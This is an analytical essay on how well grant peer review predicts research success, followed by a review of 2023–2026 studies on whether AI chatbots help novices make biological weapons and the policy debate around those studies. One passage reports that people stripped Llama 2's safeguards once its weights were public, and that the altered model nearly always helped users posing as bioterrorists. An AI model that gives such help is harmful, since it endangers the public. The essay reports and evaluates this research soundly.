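Reviewers who often disagree could still pick better projects on average. Li and Agha (2015), annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested this with 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records and backgrounds, a percentile score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

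The relationship between scores and results was strongest among the best-scored proposals, so reviewers apparently saw promise in them that the applicants' records did not reveal. Officials also seem to have used their discretion well when they occasionally funded proposals with very poor scores, because those projects tended to do better than their scores suggested.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. For a pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing by score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with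 50% by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be true. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score ten points better is associated with about 96 more citations on average, but an individual grant's citation count typically differs from the prediction by about 600. Following the scores would therefore noticeably help an agency that makes thousands of grants, but would be of very little help to someone choosing between two good proposals.

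Both studies also cover only funded grants, and Fang and colleagues narrowed the range of scores further. Reviewers may be good at rejecting weak proposals even if they cannot rank the strong ones. If the relationship between scores and results were the same for all applications, a score that explained 1% of the variation in results among the best fifth would explain about 4% among all applications. Studying only funded work can therefore make scores look less predictive than they are, but the full relationship could still be weak. Nobody can measure it directly, because many rejected projects never go ahead, and those that do usually have different funding.

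Citations are also a poor measure of relevance. A study showing that a proposed way to control AI systems cannot work might get few citations but still save other researchers years of effort.

### Evidence from AI safety

Results from medicine may not apply to research on catastrophic risk. Medical reviewers usually share established methods, whereas people who study advanced AI often disagree about which methods can work at all, so they should agree less when reviewing proposals. But a small fund receives applications ranging from hopeless to excellent, and a wider range of quality increases agreement. Reviewers from the same small community may also agree because they share untested assumptions. No funder in this field appears to have published a test in which independent reviewers scored the same proposals.

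The closest substitute is an informal survey by a blogger, who asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare hypothetical ways of helping the field. The survey measured value in extra technical researchers graduating from a programme like MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, mostly excluding people who had failed a comprehension question. The median answer valued one such researcher the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, but individual answers varied widely.

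The survey also asked about improving US policy on AI by five percentage points, which meant moving the typical outcome from the 50th to the 55th percentile of how well things might go. Respondents valued this about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One commenter thought this valuation hugely underrated the US government, which can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another said that influential think tanks were asking for only $2–5 million, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. A third commenter would probably still have chosen the videos.

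Weighting the answers by experience, or separating technical people from policy people, made little difference. The medians therefore do not simply reflect which specialists replied, but they could still be wrong. A grantmaker who accepted the medians would rank a lobbying proposal and a training proposal very differently from one who accepted the first commenter's objection, even if the two agreed on the quality of both proposals.

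Another commenter compared the survey's value for a researcher, which the blogger had rounded to $100,000, with the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. The value was four to five times the cost. This ratio may make MATS look like a better bargain than it is, because the survey asked about a typical graduate, while extra money would pay for the marginal one. Participants also usually need a lot of earlier training and support that MATS does not pay for.

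Forecasts about real grants are easier to check than these comparisons. In 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch assessed what several AI safety projects might achieve by the end of 2028 with different amounts of funding, including no money from the donor considering the grant. Forethought, a research group, counts as successful if two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action. ControlAI, a campaign group, counts as successful if it has 250 signatures from legislators, up from about 120–130.

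The forecast with the grant minus the forecast without it estimates the grant's counterfactual impact, which an ordinary score does not. For example, FutureSearch expected a grant to Timaeus, a research group, to make less difference because Timaeus had merged into a larger, well-funded organisation.

The chosen outcomes are a limited measure of success. Many AI companies and government institutes already use tools from Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, but private use does not count. A very useful group could therefore fail the test. A group could also pass it by getting officials to cite a mistaken report.

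Only one funding level will occur for each project, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the other levels. Many forecasts also depend on the assumption that governments and AI companies rarely give outsiders public credit, which led FutureSearch to lower estimates for a range of projects in its updates. If that assumption is wrong, many of the forecasts will be wrong together, and their results will provide less evidence than the number of projects suggests.

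### More reviewers, or a lottery

Averaging more independent scores reduces the effect of any one reviewer, but the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good". Funders already struggle to recruit reviewers. At UK Research and Innovation, nine out of ten people asked to review a proposal decline, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026).

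A funder can save effort by seeking extra reviews only for proposals near the funding threshold, where another opinion could change the decision. It can also define its criteria more clearly and give examples of what each score means. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains from such measures. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would have reduced disagreement in their data by only about 1.5%.

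When reviewers cannot tell which proposals are better, a funder can choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, the funder usually funds the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots for the rest. Some funders instead draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the users of this simpler design, and criticises it because a proposal may win while a clearly better one loses.

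In the three-group design, a small change in one reviewer's score can sharply change the chance of funding for a proposal near a boundary. Suppose two proposals are competing for the last grant, each with a 50% chance. If one reviewer raises a third proposal's score enough to bring it into the draw, its chance jumps from zero to one in three. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that, in data from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 0.3. A strict ranking can be even more sensitive, because the same point may turn certain rejection into certain funding. A lottery in which the odds rise gradually with the score would avoid these jumps.

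Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could identify the best 20% of proposals and choose among them at random. This would discard some useful information, because even weak predictions help when an agency makes many grants. If NIH could fund half of that group, choosing by score would give an average percentile of about 5, while a lottery would give about 10. On Li and Agha's estimates, the lottery would lead to about 8% fewer citations. A lottery limited to proposals within four percentile points of one another would reduce citations by less than 2%, and might save enough reviewing time to be worthwhile.

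Lotteries may also help unusual subjects, such as food production after a nuclear war, which few panel members are likely to know well. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, from the research-assessment reform group DORA, reports that when the Volkswagen Foundation used partial randomisation, small fields won grants more nearly in proportion to their applications. But a lottery gives a dangerous proposal the same chance as the others, so a funder would first have to remove any project that might cause serious harm.

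A lottery also lets funders measure what a grant achieves, because chance alone decides who wins. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand lottery as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A group that small can be used to detect only large effects, so small funders would need to pool their results. They would also need to measure something closer to relevance than publications, such as whether an AI company adopted a method the research produced.

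A funder that prefers not to use chance can ask reviewers for forecasts and score the forecasts later, as Coefficient Giving has done with its own staff. The forecasts should also cover proposals that narrowly fail. Many of these proposals will get money elsewhere, and their results would help show whether the funder had set its threshold in the right place.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can provide many more reviews at little cost. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* describes how the Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses them to help reject weak proposals. A model scores every proposal, and two experts quickly check the ones with the lowest scores. The foundation rejects a low-scoring proposal at this stage only if both experts consider it weak. All other proposals get three detailed expert reviews.

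This design limits the harm from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly gives a low score to 20% of good proposals, and each of the two experts wrongly dismisses 30% of those. If their errors were independent, the foundation would lose only 1.8% of good proposals at this stage. It would lose more if the model and the experts all underrated unfamiliar ideas, which is a real danger in research on new kinds of catastrophe.

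Researchers usually test a model by comparing its scores with experts' scores. As with The Unjournal's ratings, a match does not show that the model is right. Averaging several runs of the same model does not solve this, because the runs may share its errors.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests a model's reviews by making controlled changes to proposals. A funder of work on catastrophic risk could do the same by exaggerating the promised benefit in one copy of a proposal and removing a necessary step from the theory of change in another. A useful reviewer should notice the missing step and should not rate the proposal more highly because of the exaggeration. The funder could also give the altered proposals to its human reviewers, because it needs to know what errors they make too.

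## Early studies of AI and biological weapons: policy influence before strong evidence

A study can influence decisions long before anyone has tested its claims, particularly when it concerns a possible catastrophe. In 2023, several researchers asked whether AI chatbots could help people make biological weapons. The question was highly relevant because the answer could justify restrictions on AI or show that they were unnecessary. The first studies were too weak to answer it, but they soon entered the debate about regulating AI. Other researchers ran better studies over the next three years, so we can now compare the early claims with later evidence.

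### Two studies without a comparison group

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, describe a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots such as GPT-4 how someone might cause a pandemic. The paper rests on what the groups reported finding. Soice and colleagues call the exercise qualitative and admit that it lacked detailed records. They also write that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They nevertheless concluded that AI could make catastrophic biological risks worse, and recommended outside tests of new models before release, the removal of dangerous papers from training data, and screening of all orders for synthetic DNA.

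The exercise had no control group of people attempting the same task without a chatbot. Suppose eight out of ten people find some piece of information with a chatbot. If eight out of ten also find it with a search engine, the chatbot has added nothing, but if only two do, it has added a great deal. The exercise could measure only the success rate with a chatbot, and even that was unclear because participants could also use search engines on their own devices.

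A few months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models…*, compared two versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Meta had published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone could run and alter it. One version had Meta's safeguards, while other developers had removed them from the second. Seventeen people, from non-experts to graduate students in biology, openly pretended to be bioterrorists and spent one to three hours asking both versions for help obtaining a dangerous virus. The first version almost always refused, and the second nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came close.

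This is good evidence that people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. It doesn't show that the altered model helped more than the internet would have, because nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues replied to this objection in the paper, writing that chatbots make information easier to find and understand even when it is available elsewhere, and that future models would do this better. They wanted developers who publish weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it.

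Gopal and colleagues state that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded their work. Soice and colleagues name no funder. Two of them, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, also worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and co-wrote the paper by Gopal and colleagues.

### From the classroom to the Senate

Some accounts of the classroom exercise went well beyond its results. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers* reported that students had shown they could design a deadly pandemic in an hour, and that they had written the study themselves. In fact, Esvelt drafted the paper with help from GPT-4, and according to the paper, chatbots could not yet take a non-expert that far. The foundation's article discussed the exercise alongside the US Senate's efforts to learn about AI. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood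 and colleagues (2024) complained that headlines on the subject suggested AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach.

In July 2023, a month after the exercise became public, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and health security. One would order a federal assessment of the risks, and the other a strategy for dealing with them. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) refers to growing warnings that AI might help people develop biological weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (AIP) lists no action on the first bill after its introduction. The senators reintroduced the strategy bill in February 2025 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, 2025).

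The clearest link to the exercise is in Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons AI Threats*, which mentions the exercise as background to one of the senators' bills. That shows the exercise was part of the public discussion, but not that it persuaded the senators. In their bills, the senators also responded fairly sensibly to weak evidence, asking officials to study and prepare for the danger without restricting anyone's use of AI.

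Legislators also heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate panel that month about a six-month study with biosecurity experts that had found early signs of danger (Washington Times, 2023). Unless developers added safeguards, he expected a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing knowledge for a large attack. Anthropic did not publish the data, so the senators could not check its conclusion about its own product. The company also declined to comment further on the findings, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

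### A critic follows the footnotes

A blogger writing as 1a3orn examined this evidence in late 2023 in *Propaganda or Science*. The essay follows every citation about biological risk in one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). 1a3orn argued that a case against open models should show both that the models offer information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of such information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in laboratory work or materials, a perfect source of information removes only the other 0.1%.

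By 1a3orn's account, none of the cited work met this standard. Some citations were to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Another was to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an essay in which Jonas Sandbrink describes possible dangers but calls it an open question whether chatbots teach such subjects better than search engines do. The only experiment directly on the question was the MIT exercise, which Sandbrink also cited. Gopal and colleagues cited both the MIT exercise and the GovAI paper. A policymaker counting references could easily have believed that several independent studies supported the claim.

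1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the truth was. The essay lists grants of about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $5 million to GovAI and $77,000 to Sandbrink. These totals are 1a3orn's own, and a grant to an organisation does not necessarily fund a particular study. Of the two experiments, only the second names Open Philanthropy as its funder. 1a3orn acknowledged that the funder might have wanted an honest answer and overlooked the missing control groups, or that the explanation might lie between negligence and intent.

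One of the second experiment's authors replied that a control group using only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered this and decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the warning about future models. The author argued that anyone who expects AI to speed up drug research should expect it to help with weapons too, since much of the knowledge is the same.

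Other readers objected that the GovAI paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this distinction, but pointed out that the paper also advised readers to assume that the next generation could be dangerous. One of the GovAI paper's authors accepted the criticism of its biological sources and of how strongly it had made its case.

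The accusation about motives received less support. An employee of another group funded by Open Philanthropy could recall the funder asking for specific work only once in a year and a half. 1a3orn had cited with approval a paper arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A commenter pointed out that its author had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. One reader in the EA Forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* thought the charge against the funder was the most important part of the essay but was not sure it was true. A field with few large funders can neglect control groups without anyone intending it, because researchers and funders may already agree about the answer.

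A SecureBio employee offered a different defence, that some of the best evidence would be dangerous to publish. This is a real difficulty in the field, but the employee acknowledged that secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in how people interpret the evidence. Another colleague of the second paper's authors, jefftk (2023), in *Public Weights?*, liked much of the paper but thought it didn't settle on one argument.

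1a3orn was right about the evidence, but the fear that it would soon lead to a ban on open models proved wrong, at least in the United States. One commenter had thought it quite possible that the government would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years, and it did not.

### The first controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from RAND, an American research organisation, supplied the missing comparison. Teams of experts planned a hypothetical attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). The chatbots of the time made no measurable difference to the risk.

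Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating RAND's finding of no effect as conclusive, since the study had only 15 teams. With so few teams, one exceptionally able team can hide or imitate an effect of AI. Mouton and colleagues recognised that their method was sensitive to individual participants, and wanted later studies to test more models with more people. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* was posted on the EA Forum by someone who had shared the earlier warnings in a newsletter and therefore felt responsible for publicising the negative result too.

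OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. They answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning that gains this large could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

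The result fell short of statistical significance partly because OpenAI used a stricter threshold to account for testing many outcomes at once. A footnote says that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The gain among experts matters because, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues, the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A small improvement for a trained biologist could be worse than a large one for someone who still could not do the work.

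OpenAI was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, but it did not treat the lack of a statistically significant result as proof of safety. It argued that ordinary statistical tests mainly guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger might do much more harm. It also found that dangerous information was easier to obtain online than its staff had expected, which suggested that laboratory skills were the larger obstacle. A written test could not show whether AI helped people acquire those skills.

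### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks, using harmless materials. The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

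| Success rate | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core tasks: assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, too few for the trial to measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would find a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73% of the time if it tripled them.

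The null result therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, or even a doubling, but it is strong evidence against a very large one. Four of the 77 novices using mid-2025 models completed the core tasks in eight weeks. A standard 95% interval for that success rate reaches only about 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters expected.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest gain in growing cells. That gain was significant only among the 128 people who attended regularly, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four separate tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who fails an early step cannot reach later ones, so an early lead tends to carry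 through.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

Participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

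The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither controlled the design. Registering the plan in advance and hiding participants' groups from the assessors made it harder for the funders' interests to affect the results. Anjali Gopal, the second 2023 experiment's lead author, was working at Anthropic by then and helped with the trial. Her involvement is some evidence that people worried about this danger will support research that might not confirm it.

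### Why newer models may differ

Participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. New models may make fewer mistakes, and tools built for biology may help with the technical problems that stopped many of the novices. People are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

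*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, reached a much more worrying conclusion. It reports that AI often raised novices to expert level or beyond on biological tasks done entirely on a computer, and that the models' safeguards did little to stop them. The two studies are compatible if AI can already supply much of the knowledge but not the practical skill. Amodei's 2023 forecast was about knowledge, so the computer-based study partly supports it, but the laboratory trial shows why filling the gaps in someone's knowledge may not be enough.

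OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises stronger safeguards as the company's models improve and wider access for qualified defenders. This does not contradict the trial, because a company can add protection when it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not measured how much its model would help a novice in a laboratory. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models. The participants in 2025 used models without the usual safety filters, so ordinary users of the same models would probably have received less help. The second 2023 experiment showed that such filters offer little protection on a model whose weights are public.

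### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Measures adopted before the evidence is strong may prove useless or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, the danger may arrive before they have prepared for it.

One argument for acting early is that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of this figure comes from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year,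 so the full estimate requires a larger increase or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the second 2023 experiment by arguing that the risks of open models were overstated. He thought the greater danger was regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. 1a3orn argued that if open models helped cure several cancers, the benefit could outweigh many small attacks. Others replied that the benefit should be weighed against a pandemic, which could kill far more people than any attack so far.

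Delaying publication can be better than publishing at once or banning it, but only if someone uses the time to learn something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would substantially help attackers, in which case publishing its weights would do 200 units of harm on average. Withholding the weights permanently would lose 30 units of benefit. Waiting for a controlled trial would lose 4 units, and the trial would wrongly classify 5% of harmless models as dangerous.

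| Choice | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Publish now | 20 units |
| Never publish | 30 units |
| Wait for a trial that detects 36% of dangerous models | 19 units |
| Wait for a trial that detects 90% of dangerous models | 10 units |

The weaker trial has a 36% chance of detecting a danger, the same chance Hong and colleagues had of detecting a doubling of the odds, and is barely worth waiting for. The stronger trial halves the expected loss. A developer or government could also make a small trial more useful by requiring less evidence before taking further precautions, as OpenAI's argument about missed dangers suggests, but more models would then fail despite being harmless.

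This calculation assumes that the delay ends. 1a3orn doubted that it would, because regulators dislike risk and seldom loosen their rules. If the delay in this example had more than about a 40% chance of becoming permanent whatever the trial found, publishing at once would be better than waiting even for the stronger trial. A commenter who favoured temporary regulation suggested a time limit or a fixed date for re-evaluation. Under a time limit, the rule lapses unless someone makes a new case for it. That is safer for developers, but a review date is safer for the public if officials might fail to renew a rule that is still needed. In either case, the government should say beforehand which results would lead it to relax or tighten the rule.

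### Making thin evidence safer to use

Decision-makers will sometimes have to act on evidence that is too weak, indirect or untested to justify much confidence. They can reduce the danger by matching the measure to the strength of the evidence. The classroom exercise was enough to justify a government study or a better experiment, which are both cheap and easy to stop, but not a permanent ban on open models. The case for screening synthetic DNA orders is stronger because screening would guard against dangerous orders whether or not the buyer had used AI.

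Funders can insist on a control group when they approve a grant, which is much easier than adding one after publication. They may still fund a quick demonstration without one. In that case, the researchers should state prominently that the study can't show whether AI helped more than the internet.

Researchers could also give separate probabilities for their claims about present and future models. Gopal and colleagues might have written that they were almost certain people could remove Llama 2's safeguards, unsure whether the model helped more than a search engine, and fairly confident that a model in five years would. Readers could then have accepted the first claim without assuming that the experiment proved the others. Later studies could test the other two, as the laboratory trial tested the forecasts of how many novices would succeed.

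Disclosure should cover an author's employer as well as the grant for the study. A policy paper could also state how many independent experiments support each important claim, so that readers do not mistake five citations of one classroom exercise for five findings. The Unjournal's practice of reviewing influential work first would also help, if reviewers check claims before legislators rely on them.

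Funders need a different way to check secret evidence. Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs but offered to consider requests for them from readers with a legitimate interest. 1a3orn wanted researchers with secret evidence to go further by inviting trusted critics to work with them and paying for their time. A funder could give two or three such critics access to the confidential data and let them publish their opinion of how well it supports the conclusion, without revealing the data.
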